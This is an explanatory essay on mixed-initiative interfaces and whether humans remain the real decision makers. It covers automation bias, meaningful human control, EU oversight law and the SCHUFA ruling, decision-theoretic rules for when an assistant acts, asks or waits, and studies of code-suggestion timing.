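# Mixed-initiative interfaces and whether humans stay the real decision makers

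## What is a mixed-initiative interface, and what does the grain of assistance mean?

A mixed-initiative interface is one in which both the person and the system can start actions, make proposals and change the shared work. For example, a programmer types half a line and the editor offers the rest. A radiologist reads a scan on which software has already marked a suspicious area. An AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out many steps toward a goal set by a person, edits a dozen files and then asks for approval. In each case, the machine does part of the work while the person remains, at least formally, in charge of the result.

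How designers arrange the exchange partly determines whether that person still decides or only confirms what the machine proposes. Researchers were debating such arrangements well before language models existed, and much of today's vocabulary comes from that debate.

### Direct manipulation and software agents

In the 1990s, specialists in human–computer interaction disagreed about how interfaces should develop. One camp favoured direct manipulation, in which users do everything themselves through visible controls. They point at objects and move them, see the effect at once and can reverse it. The other favoured software agents, programs that learn a user's habits and act on the user's behalf. Shneiderman and Maes (1997) set out both positions in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, which contains excerpts from their public debates.

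Ben Shneiderman, who had coined the term direct manipulation in 1982, showed a program called FilmFinder. It displayed about 1,500 films as coloured dots, arranged by year and popularity. Users moved sliders to remove films that were too long or of the wrong kind, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 films remained. He was mainly concerned with who is responsible for a choice. He argued that people can answer for their choices when they can see their options and predict what each control will do, whereas talk of "intelligent" software encourages everyone to treat the computer as responsible.

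Pattie Maes replied that the Web was too large and disordered for such displays, that the typical user was no longer a professional, and that overloaded people have to delegate. Her group's Kasbah system let someone hand the sale of a used CD to an agent, with an asking price of $12, a floor of $9 and two months to find a buyer. She did not mind losing control of the details, and said she would not repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so. But she limited her own work to tasks where mistakes, such as suggesting the wrong web page, do little harm. An agent with permission to send messages or change a company's files falls outside that limit.

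Maes and Shneiderman were closer than the title of their debate implies. Maes called the approaches complementary and imagined a FilmFinder in which an agent highlights promising areas while the user still operates the sliders. Shneiderman accepted hidden adaptation, like that in a car engine, as long as the driver can still predict what the pedal does. Both tended to describe control as something users feel. Maes said users must never "feel out of control", and Shneiderman wanted to preserve their "sense of control". But a person may feel in control while having very little influence on the outcome, and neither speaker offered a way to tell when this is happening.

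### LookOut

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Eric Horvitz (1999) proposed combining the two approaches. He argued that earlier agents guessed poorly at what users wanted, acted at bad moments, gave too little weight to the downsides of unwanted help, and offered users few chances to steer the service or repair its results. In response, he set out twelve design principles, including that an assistant should allow for uncertainty about the user's goal and that the user should be able to summon it, dismiss it and refine its output easily.

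His example was LookOut, a scheduling assistant that ran on top of Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want the calendar. Its developers had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. A rule that weighed expected benefits against drawbacks then determined whether LookOut did nothing, asked the user or went ahead. If it went ahead, it extracted a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If a colleague had written yesterday about meeting "tomorrow", LookOut entered the meeting under today. The user could correct the entry before saving it.

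LookOut's designers treated who starts the help, when it is offered and how much is given as separate settings, though people often treat them as one. In manual mode, LookOut acted only after a click on its icon, while in the automated modes it could start by itself. In an intermediate setting, a red check mark appeared on the icon whenever the automated version would have acted, and the user could hover over it to see the intended action. To time LookOut's offers, Horvitz and his colleagues recorded how long several users spent on a message before calling up the scheduling service. They found that the time rose with message length and then levelled off, and they delayed the offers to match. LookOut also varied how much it did. When it could not establish a particular day and hour, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the appointment to the user. Horvitz described this as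 a preference for "doing less" but doing it correctly.

LookOut was a research testbed, and the paper is stronger on design than on evidence. It includes the timing data but no comparison of people scheduling with and without LookOut, so it cannot show whether the assistant improved or worsened anyone's decisions.

Language models have renewed interest in the idea. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-Initiative Context*, apply it to the conversation history a chatbot works from. In their prototype, Contextify, the AI can suggest moving a digression onto its own branch, but nothing moves until the user approves. As with LookOut's unsaved appointment, the user makes the final decision, though requiring approval does not by itself ensure that anyone has considered the proposal carefully.

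### Grain, and what it is not

The grain of assistance is how much work the AI hands over between one chance for the person to judge it and the next. It can be as small as a single word or as large as a finished project. An agent that writes ten functions and stops after each one for the programmer to read works at a finer grain than an agent that presents all ten together, even if the code is identical. Text that scrolls past faster than anyone can read doesn't make the grain finer, because it gives the person no extra chance to judge the work.

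Grain differs from the stage of the task that a machine takes over. The field's usual framework, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and acting. In a hospital, software might draw attention to an abnormal reading, combine symptoms into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the infusion pump. The machine's share of any stage, or level of automation, can also vary. It might list some options, carry out one unless the person vetoes it, or proceed alone. Researchers often combine stage and level into a single "degree of automation", which, as *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* explains, rises with higher levels and later stages.

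The grain of assistance, meaning the size of each contribution the system makes, is independent of how much of the analysis the system does. A system that labels a scan "malignant" contributes one word but completes the analysis, while a system that retrieves forty pages of patient records leaves the analysis to the doctor.

The grain of assistance is separate from its timing and from who initiates it. A system can offer the same draft letter before or after someone has formed a view, and with or without being asked. If a study compares an unrequested word with a requested paragraph, it changes both grain and initiative, and any difference in how people behave could come from either.

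### One email at five grains

Suppose the owner of a small furniture workshop receives an angry email from a regular customer. The customer's table arrived two weeks late, and he or she wants a full refund. Part of the delay happened because the customer had given an old address, a fact that appears only in an earlier exchange.

| Grain | What the assistant supplies | What the owner can judge before the customer sees it |
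|---|---|---|
| Word completion | "inconvenience", after "sorry for the" | Each word, against a sentence the owner already has in mind |
| Sentence suggestion | "We would be happy to offer you a refund." | One complete statement or promise |
| Full draft | An apology, an account of the delay and an offer | The whole letter, including promises the owner had not considered |
| Draft with a recommended decision | "Refund 20 per cent", with reasons and a letter to match | The recommendation and the letter, provided the owner checks the facts behind them |
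| Sending without review | A reply in the customer's inbox | Nothing; the owner can only make repairs afterwards |

At the finest grain, the writer has mostly decided what to say, and the assistant saves typing. Even so, a single word such as "Unfortunately" at the start of a sentence can all but commit the writer to a refusal.

The full draft contains a decision about the refund even if nobody has labelled it as one, and the owner may check the letter's tone without considering the offer. At the next grain, the assistant does more of the work, but the decision is separate from the letter's text, so the owner can see it and question it. A coarser grain therefore does not always mean the owner exercises less judgement, because layout matters too. The stage also changes in this row, because the assistant now openly helps to choose, and in the last row it acts as well. Designers often change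 grain and stage together, which is one reason people confuse them.

If the owner doesn't review letters before they are sent, the next chance to judge them comes whenever the owner happens to look. That might be when the customer replies, or at the end of the month, after two hundred letters have gone out.

### Following too readily, and not at all

Now suppose the assistant never consulted the earlier exchange. It drafts a reply accepting full blame for the delay, and the reply reads well and looks correct. If the owner forgets the old address and sends it, that is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or to miss what it leaves out, despite evidence against it. Researchers call the owner's lapse an error of omission. If the owner had the earlier exchange open on the screen and accepted the draft's account anyway, it would be an error of commission.

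Over-reliance, the broader term, means relying on an aid more than its accuracy warrants. It can occur when no contrary evidence is in view, because the person has stopped looking for any. In Shneiderman's example, a colleague used his autofocus camera to photograph one of the debates, and almost all the pictures came out blurred because the camera had focused on the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman divided the blame among himself, for not explaining the camera, the colleague who used it, and possibly the manufacturer, for a design that gave no warning.

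People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice, which is called under-reliance. In the same debate, Shneiderman pointed to cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where operators tend to switch off an automatic system if they cannot predict what it will do, and may then lose its help in an emergency. The workshop owner who deletes every draft unread avoids the assistant's mistakes, but will also miss a correct warning about the old address.

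### Does more automation make failures worse?

Older research on automation predicts that as the machine does more, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people cope worse when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Lisanne Bainbridge had discussed the same tension in 1983 among the "ironies of automation".

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is degree of automation). For each experiment, the analysts ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by results, then calculated how far the two rankings agreed on a scale from −1 to +1. The average was +0.51 for routine performance, but −0.34 for performance after a breakdown, when people had to take the task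 back. Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening in the system, also declined with more automation (−0.29).

The trade-off looked steepest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the averages were +0.68 and −0.90. The boundary would matter for AI assistants because a draft with a recommended decision falls on the action-choosing side. But only two of the six experiments tested a breakdown, so the second figure is tentative. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that there was little data at the time on real operators in complex workplaces.

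In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied licensed crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator with differing degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with more automation, although it was predicted to fall, and the expected effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear.

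Wickens and colleagues answered that the experiment had not tested their claim. The lumberjack effect concerns faults in the automation itself, but the automation in this study, a computerised system that helped crews run procedures, worked throughout. The fault was in a plant valve, which good support might well help a crew find. Wickens and colleagues also objected that the study had no measure of routine performance, that its questionnaire covered which plant readings mattered but not what those readings were, and that eight crews per condition might be too few to reveal a difference. Operators did, however, report more trouble staying "in the loop" as automation increased. In a rejoinder, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion. They hold more generally that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so laboratory results are a poor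 basis for predicting how people will perform in complex ones.

The objection about the valve seems the strongest one for AI assistants. A language model seldom stops working outright. More often it produces a wrong answer that looks right, which the nuclear crews never faced from their support system. But the meta-analysis is also an imperfect guide. Its recovery measure covered complete breakdowns, after which people had to work by hand, whereas a plausible wrong answer doesn't alert anyone to the failure. It also ranked degrees of automation, which are not the same as grains. The lumberjack effect is a good reason to look for harm at coarser grains, but it doesn't replace evidence that the harm exists.

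Modest assistance can also be unsafe. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) examined simulated air traffic control in which participants had both a simple aid that highlighted aircraft and more advanced automation. Participants were worse at detecting failures of the automation when the highlighting failed too, which suggests that they had let it direct their attention. In the furniture workshop, the equivalent would be software that writes nothing but highlights the messages that seem relevant to the complaint, and misses the one with the old address.

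## What makes a person the real decision maker?

Suppose a loan officer handles 100 applications in a week, and an AI system recommends approving or refusing each one. She confirms 98 of the recommendations and changes two. The bank's records name her as the person who decided all 100 cases.

That description may be accurate. If the system was right 98 times, an officer who studied every file could end the week with the same record as one who clicked "confirm" without reading. People who check a working calculator by hand also agree with it almost every time. We therefore can't tell who is deciding from agreement alone, and the cases worth examining are those where the system was wrong. Each of the three imaginary officers below confirms 98 recommendations.

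| Officer | Wrong recommendations out of 100 | Wrong ones she changes | Right ones she changes | Wrong outcomes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The correction rate is the share of the system's errors that the person corrects. It is 100 per cent for Officer A, 20 per cent for Officer B and zero for Officer C. Officer A had only two errors to catch, so she may have been lucky. Officer B is an example of nominal oversight, in which a person formally approves results but rarely changes a wrong one. Officer C leaves the bank worse off than if it had used the system alone.

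A comparison like this needs an independent way to tell that a recommendation was wrong. That is hard in lending, because a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Errors of fact are easier to use, such as when the system counts a debt as unpaid although the applicant settled it last year.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. The best-known philosophical account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). It builds on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are morally responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper extends this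 theory to processes that run partly through machines, and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The first is tracking. The whole system, including the machine, its interface and the people who operate it, must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. The test is whether the result would have changed to match if the facts or reasons had been different. They took this idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and they illustrate it with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf, so a good record does not prove tracking.

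A lending model could have the same flaw. Suppose it marks down everyone from a district where many borrowers once defaulted. Its recommendations may be right most of the time, but it would recommend refusing a resident with a secure income and no debts. The bank checks applicants to find out whether they can afford the loan. Its process as a whole still tracks that reason if the officer notices such applicants and approves them, but not if she confirms the refusals.

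The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when nobody means any harm. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that responsibility lies with the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. At the bank, the model's developers may know that it handles self-employed applicants badly and expect loan officers to compensate. The officer accepts that the decisions are hers, but nobody has told her about the weakness, so neither she nor the developers meet both requirements.

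Neither condition guarantees that the loan officer herself decides anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons the system should track, and allow that they may be those of designers or legislators. A self-driving car, for instance, should follow society's traffic rules even if its driver interprets them differently. If the bank's credit committee understands the model, accepts responsibility for it and has made sure that it follows a sound lending policy, the loans could be under meaningful human control even if the officer contributes nothing to the decisions. On their account, meaningful human control can also serve bad ends, because a system can faithfully track the reasons of someone who wants to do wrong.

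Kozlovski (2025) notes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that lawyers still find the concept of meaningful human control vague and dispute it, although the literature agrees that "mere" control is not enough when people have to supervise systems much faster than themselves.

### Four conditions for the person at the screen

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if he or she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. In their view, the first three amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also wants to do the job properly.

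Causal power means being able to change the outcome. The officer has a button for this, but Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. If every change the officer made went to a second reviewer who routinely restored the original recommendation, the button would have no effect on the loans. Liu and Xu similarly argue that if a doctor disputes an AI diagnosis, the system must let the doctor revise it, and the revision must take effect.

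Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see what is at risk and what to do about it. The officer would need the applicant's documents as well as the system's summary, time to compare the two, and some idea of which information the system used. She doesn't need perfect knowledge, but if she has only the summary and it leaves out the letter confirming that the applicant settled the debt, she can be attentive and well-meaning and still have no way to find the error.

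Self-control covers the ability to choose and carry out a course of action, which includes paying attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who watches over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. Reliable systems make this worse, because it is rational to attend to something else when a system is nearly always right. A long run without bad consequences can also produce what earlier researchers called "learned carelessness". For example, an officer who has confirmed 60 correct recommendations in a row has good reason to stop checking before a wrong one appears.

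Fitting intentions are the easiest to overlook, because the officer may be honest and still lack them. If the bank pays her for each file she closes, each careful check costs her money. If she must write a report whenever she changes a recommendation but not when she confirms one, she has a reason to confirm doubtful ones. Sterz and colleagues hypothesize that such a reporting duty could discourage people from overriding the system.

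These conditions explain why a check might fail and suggest repairs. They can't show how often checks fail, because Sterz and colleagues reached them by conceptual argument, deliberately left terms such as "sufficient" knowledge open, and treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. They acknowledge that it will often take empirical research to learn which features of a job or interface support each condition.

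*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a system in a scenario that ended with a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. People seem to notice when a choice is missing. The loan officer's situation is less obvious because she has a choice on the screen, and she might feel fully responsible even if her changes had no effect.

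For the same reason, it is risky to treat a satisfying job as evidence of control. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design of oversight work, and links causal power to whether overseers identify with their role and find their contribution meaningful. Those feelings may well keep overseers motivated but, like the "sense of control" Shneiderman and Maes discussed, they don't show that overseers affect the outcome.

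### Where the law draws the line

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as presented on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also supply each system in a way that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

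Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in this list. The powers to reverse and to stop correspond to causal power and self-control, and understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent. They also point out that the list covers the system's output but not its input, so an overseer might understand what a score means without knowing that it rests on an outdated debt record.

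All five items describe what overseers must be able to do. A bank could provide training, a warning about automation bias and a working override button, and its officers could still confirm every wrong recommendation. The general requirement that oversight be effective might rule this out, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes as an unsolved problem the lack of clear standards for when oversight is "effective" or when overseers recognise automation bias.

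Article 14 does not apply yet either. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. For AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed the rules because the technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. A system already in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank that installs a lending model in 2026 and does not significantly change its design could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years.

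Article 22 of an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) in case C-634/21, usually known as SCHUFA, limits how far lenders can avoid this rule simply by having an employee approve each result.

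A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay, supplied negative information about her. When she asked what data SCHUFA held, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. The EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The EU court reasoned that if only the bank's final step counted as the decision, people could get no explanation from either side, because the agency would have no duty to give one and the bank generally wouldn't have the information.

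This kind of scoring is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards. The judges left the German court to assess whether German law contained a valid exception (Court press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023).

The legal test thus depends more on what lenders do with a score than on their job titles and procedures. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, whether a score has such an effect depends mainly on the lenders' behaviour. The judges relied on the referring court's description of that behaviour rather than investigating it themselves (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

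The ruling only partly fits the loan officer. The Court looked at what happened after low scores, whereas her 98 per cent covers both approvals and refusals. If the system recommended refusing ten applicants and both of her changes were among them, she refused eight of the ten. If both changes were among the approvals, she refused all ten. The judges were also concerned about an agency and a bank each saying the other was responsible, a problem that doesn't arise in the same form when a bank runs its own model. Their test also measures how much a lender depends on the score, regardless of whether the score is right, so a bank that follows an excellent score for good reasons depends on it as much as one that follows a bad score out of habit.

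### Oversight as cover

A rule that requires a human check may do harm if the check is only nominal. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found that they rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Where the assumption is false, the policies give governments a false sense of security and legitimise faulty or controversial tools without fixing their flaws. They also let agencies and vendors avoid accountability. In the bank's case, managers who doubt the lending model may approve it because an officer will look at every file, and nobody then asks whether the model is good enough to use.

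Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and the plan would then need democratic review. Sterz and colleagues agree that the evidence on human oversight is mixed, but they cite studies in which operators did catch automated errors, and they warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has settled what effective oversight means. The two positions are compatible in practice, because Green objects to taking effective oversight for granted. If a bank could show that its officers correct most of the model's mistakes, that would answer much of his complaint.

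In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents involving automated systems, along with their press coverage, and described how responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over the system. The name comes from the crumple zones in cars, which absorb the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary of her work by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. Case studies like these show that such misplaced blame occurs, but not how common it is.

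If the bank refuses the applicant who had settled her debt, her complaint will lead to the officer's name. Whether the officer deserves the blame depends partly on whether she could see the letter about the debt and how many minutes she had for the file. An organisation can always find someone who signed, but given Elish's argument, it shouldn't treat that as tracing, which requires a person who understood the system and could have prevented the harm.

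### Choosing what to delegate

People often delegate sensibly by handing over a whole class of decisions rather than deciding each case, as Maes's remark about her car's engine suggests. If a credit manager has tested a model on past applications and found that it handles small, routine loans better than the staff do, she could reasonably let it decide those loans alone. She would still control the lending, because she chose what to hand over and could take it back.

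Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven support this view. They argue that a person can be in control without acting directly, or close in time and place to the result. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because choosing that method was a decision too. They also discuss pilots, who by default leave split-second emergencies to a collision-avoidance system. Pilots can override it, and they are responsible for checking beforehand, or having others check, that the aircraft will let them do what they ought to do. If a pilot neglects that check and then can't prevent a collision, the pilot is responsible because of the earlier failure.

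Delegation counts as control only under certain conditions, however, or else any neglect could count as control. In the debate over autonomous weapons, Roorda argued that commanders keep enough control if they follow proper targeting procedures before launching one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that commanders can exercise control before launch, but doubt that the procedures are enough, since commanders may not understand the weapons well enough to judge when they are safe to use. A credit manager who buys a lending model on the strength of a sales presentation is in a similar position, because she doesn't know what she has delegated.

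The power to take a task back can also weaken. It requires someone to notice that the model has become worse, staff who can still assess an application by hand, and a process that can run without the model. If the manager receives only monthly totals of approved loans, she won't learn that the model has started to misread settled debts, and her right to withdraw it becomes a formality, much like the officer's override button.

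Liu and Xu suggest matching delegation to risk. They would let AI decide routine matters alone, only propose decisions when the risk is moderate, and only support a human's decision when the stakes are high. This is a reasonable starting point, but giving a person the formal final say in high-risk cases recreates the problem of the officer and her 98 confirmations.

When the manager delegates lending decisions, she still controls the policy, but no person has considered whether this applicant settled her debt. The GDPR partly addresses this. If the lender relies on consent or contractual necessity, the applicant has at least the right to obtain human intervention, state her view and contest the result. That right helps only if the employee reviewing the case can see the evidence and change the outcome.

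### Observable tests

An outside observer can look for real control without relying on job titles or on how much in charge people feel. The first test below is the most direct, and the others help explain its result.

- When the system is wrong, does the person end up with the right outcome, and does he or she leave correct recommendations alone? The overall agreement rate answers neither question.
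- If a relevant fact in the case changes, such as a settled debt, does the result change with it? It should stay the same when only an irrelevant detail changes.
- Does an override take effect? Later reviewers may quietly reverse it, or the person may pay for it in extra work or lost income.
- Could the person have found the error with the information on the screen and the time available?
- Can someone name the system's main weaknesses and also accept responsibility for its results? If the knowledge and the responsibility belong to different people, tracing fails.
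- Where people have delegated a task, who set its limits, do they hear about errors, and could they do the work another way if they withdrew it tomorrow?

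## How should an assistant choose between acting, asking and waiting?

When a user receives an email that reads "Could we meet on Thursday to go over the budget?", a scheduling assistant such as LookOut can create an appointment, ask whether the user wants one, or wait. It has to choose without knowing whether the user wants to go. If it acts too readily, it takes over choices the user would have made differently, but if it asks about everything, it saves the user very little work.

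Horvitz treated the choice between acting, asking and waiting as a problem in decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. Many later systems use rules like his, usually with one part replaced by something easier to measure.

### The expected-utility rule

The assistant first estimates the probability that the user has a certain goal, given evidence such as the text of the email. Horvitz writes this as p(G|E), or p for short.

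The designer or the user then assigns a utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the user, to each pairing of a response with the presence or absence of the goal. The assistant weights the two utilities of each response by their probabilities and adds them up. For acting, the sum is:

expected utility of acting = p × (utility of acting if the goal is present) + (1 − p) × (utility of acting if the goal is absent)

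The assistant does the same for asking and waiting, then picks the response with the highest total. The numbers below are invented but follow the usual pattern Horvitz describes, in which acting is better than asking if the user has the goal and worse if the user doesn't.

| Response | Utility if the user wants an appointment | Utility if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.4p |
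| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.2p |
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |

If p is 0.2, waiting scores 0.72, asking 0.64 and acting 0.20, so the assistant should wait. When p is 0.5, asking scores highest, at 0.70, and when p is 0.9, acting scores highest, at 0.90.

Each threshold between responses is the value of p at which two of the expressions are equal. Waiting and asking tie when 0.8 − 0.4p = 0.6 + 0.2p, which gives p = 0.33. Asking and acting tie when 0.6 + 0.2p = p, which gives p = 0.75. The assistant therefore waits below 0.33, asks between 0.33 and 0.75, and acts above 0.75. If it had no way to ask, it would switch from waiting to acting at 0.57.

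A wrong action does real damage if the assistant emails an acceptance to twelve people instead of filling in a draft. If the utility of an unwanted action is therefore −3 instead of 0, acting scores p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, and beats asking only when p is above about 0.95. An assistant that is 85 per cent sure should then ask, although it should act when the utility is 0. Horvitz used a scale from 0 to 1, but rescaling all six numbers to that range would not change the thresholds.

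The probability p covers only what the user wants. An assistant may be almost certain that the user wants an appointment and still enter the wrong day. The utility of acting on a real goal is then an average over good and bad attempts, rather than 1. This matters for language models, which can understand a request and still make a mistake carrying it out.

LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or simply set the two thresholds. Users who did either were delegating in the same way as the credit manager who decides which loans a model may handle alone. If they never changed the settings, the designer's defaults determined when LookOut consulted them.

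### Costs that somebody has to add

The formula accepts any utilities, so it reflects a drawback only if someone has included it. Horvitz included the user's attention. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting rises. It falls when the user is in a hurry, because waiting is then less attractive.

A designer can easily apply a penalty for distraction in the wrong place. Suppose the designer decides that questions annoy people and subtracts 0.2 from both utilities for asking. Asking is then never the best response, and the assistant switches from waiting to acting at a probability of 0.57. The designer wanted fewer interruptions, but the assistant now acts without permission when it is only 60 per cent sure. If an unexpected calendar window is just as distracting as a question, the designer should also subtract 0.2 from both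 utilities for acting. The assistant then asks between 0.67 and 0.75 and acts above 0.75, as it did originally.

The example also ignores what users could learn by doing the work. Waiting scores only 0.4 when users have the goal, because they must do the work themselves. If the practice is worth 0.2, waiting scores 0.6 and the assistant should hold back until p reaches 0.5. People learn little from entering appointments, but a student writing a first sorting program might learn a lot.

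*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes this term in the choice. For each decision, a system can offer no support, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or help on request. It learns a policy for choosing among these options, which can aim to improve both the accuracy of the present decision and the person's accuracy on later tasks without AI. Because one choice affects the next, the method evaluates whole sequences of decisions, whereas the basic rule considers each email separately.

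The user's future ability to judge is harder to include in the formula. Asking scores 0.6 when the goal is absent because the example assumes that the user will say no. Suppose that after months of routine questions the user wrongly says yes half the time. The utility then falls to 0.3, halfway between a successful refusal and an unwanted action, and asking is the best choice only when the probability of the goal is between 0.56 and 0.60. An assistant that used the new figure would therefore almost stop asking. It would be better for the assistant to recognize that its earlier questions had helped to cause the problem, but the formula covers only the present choice.

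### When to show a code suggestion

C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the completion feature in Cursor, an AI code editor, runs whenever a developer types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The feature runs too often to ask in words, so it either shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with a keystroke, or shows nothing.

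Early work on filtering code suggestions used records of past sessions to predict which ones a programmer would reject, and hid them. This predicts whether the user will press a key instead of inferring whether they have a goal. Acceptance is easy to record, but people also accept code they haven't read properly.

Timing alone has a large effect on how often developers accept code suggestions. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) followed nine experienced developers through three periods of at least two weeks each. The developers accepted 4.9 per cent of suggestions when these appeared after every keystroke, 15.4 per cent when they appeared after a fixed pause (between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds, depending on the day), and 18.6 per cent when the pause adapted to the developer. Rejections within 0.3 seconds, too fast for anyone to have read the code, fell from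 8.7 per cent of all rejections to 0.36 per cent.

In the adaptive version, a language model classified the developer's work once a minute as writing new code or debugging, and the pause could be slightly longer for debugging. Within the allowed range, the pause became shorter if the developer had recently accepted many suggestions and longer if they had rejected them.

Most of the gain came from waiting about a second. The extra gain from adapting the delay is less certain, because the periods ran one after another and the statistical test treated about 2,000 suggestions from nine people as independent. The feedback loop is also worrying, because a developer who accepts everything without reading gets suggestions sooner and has less time to think before the next one.

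An assistant can decide whether to offer a suggestion without looking at the code. In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) based this decision on typing speed, editing activity and movement between files. Over four months, acceptance rose from 18.4 to 34.2 per cent, while the filter suppressed 35 per cent of low-value requests. Hiding suggestions probably explains only part of the rise. If each request produces one suggestion, removing 35 per cent of them could raise acceptance to only about 28 per cent, even if developers would have rejected every suggestion removed.

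Cursor trained its completion model on users' own acceptances and rejections, and reports 21 per cent fewer suggestions with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If the 28 per cent is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer that they didn't want. Reducing these interruptions is a real improvement, but the figures don't show whether the accepted code was any better.

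GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first optimised its Copilot assistant for acceptance of its suggestions, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple ones. It added other measures, including how many accepted characters stay in the final code. That measure counts against suggestions that programmers accept and soon delete, but it doesn't catch errors that nobody notices, because those stay in the code too.

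### Help that nobody asked for

Some assistants start conversations or edit files unprompted, so a badly timed offer disrupts the user more than a line of grey suggested text does. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) gave 18 programmers three versions of an assistant. The first responded to prompts and comments, the second also intervened without being asked, and the third added a visible cursor for the AI and separate conversation threads attached to parts of the code.

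Participants engaged usefully with 53 per cent of 398 unrequested interventions. They ignored or missed 35 per cent, and 12 per cent disrupted their work. On a seven-point scale, they rated disruption at 1.6 for the version that mostly waited, 4.6 for the one that intervened and 3.8 for the one with the visible cursor. Many said they felt more efficient with unrequested help, but their task times didn't differ significantly.

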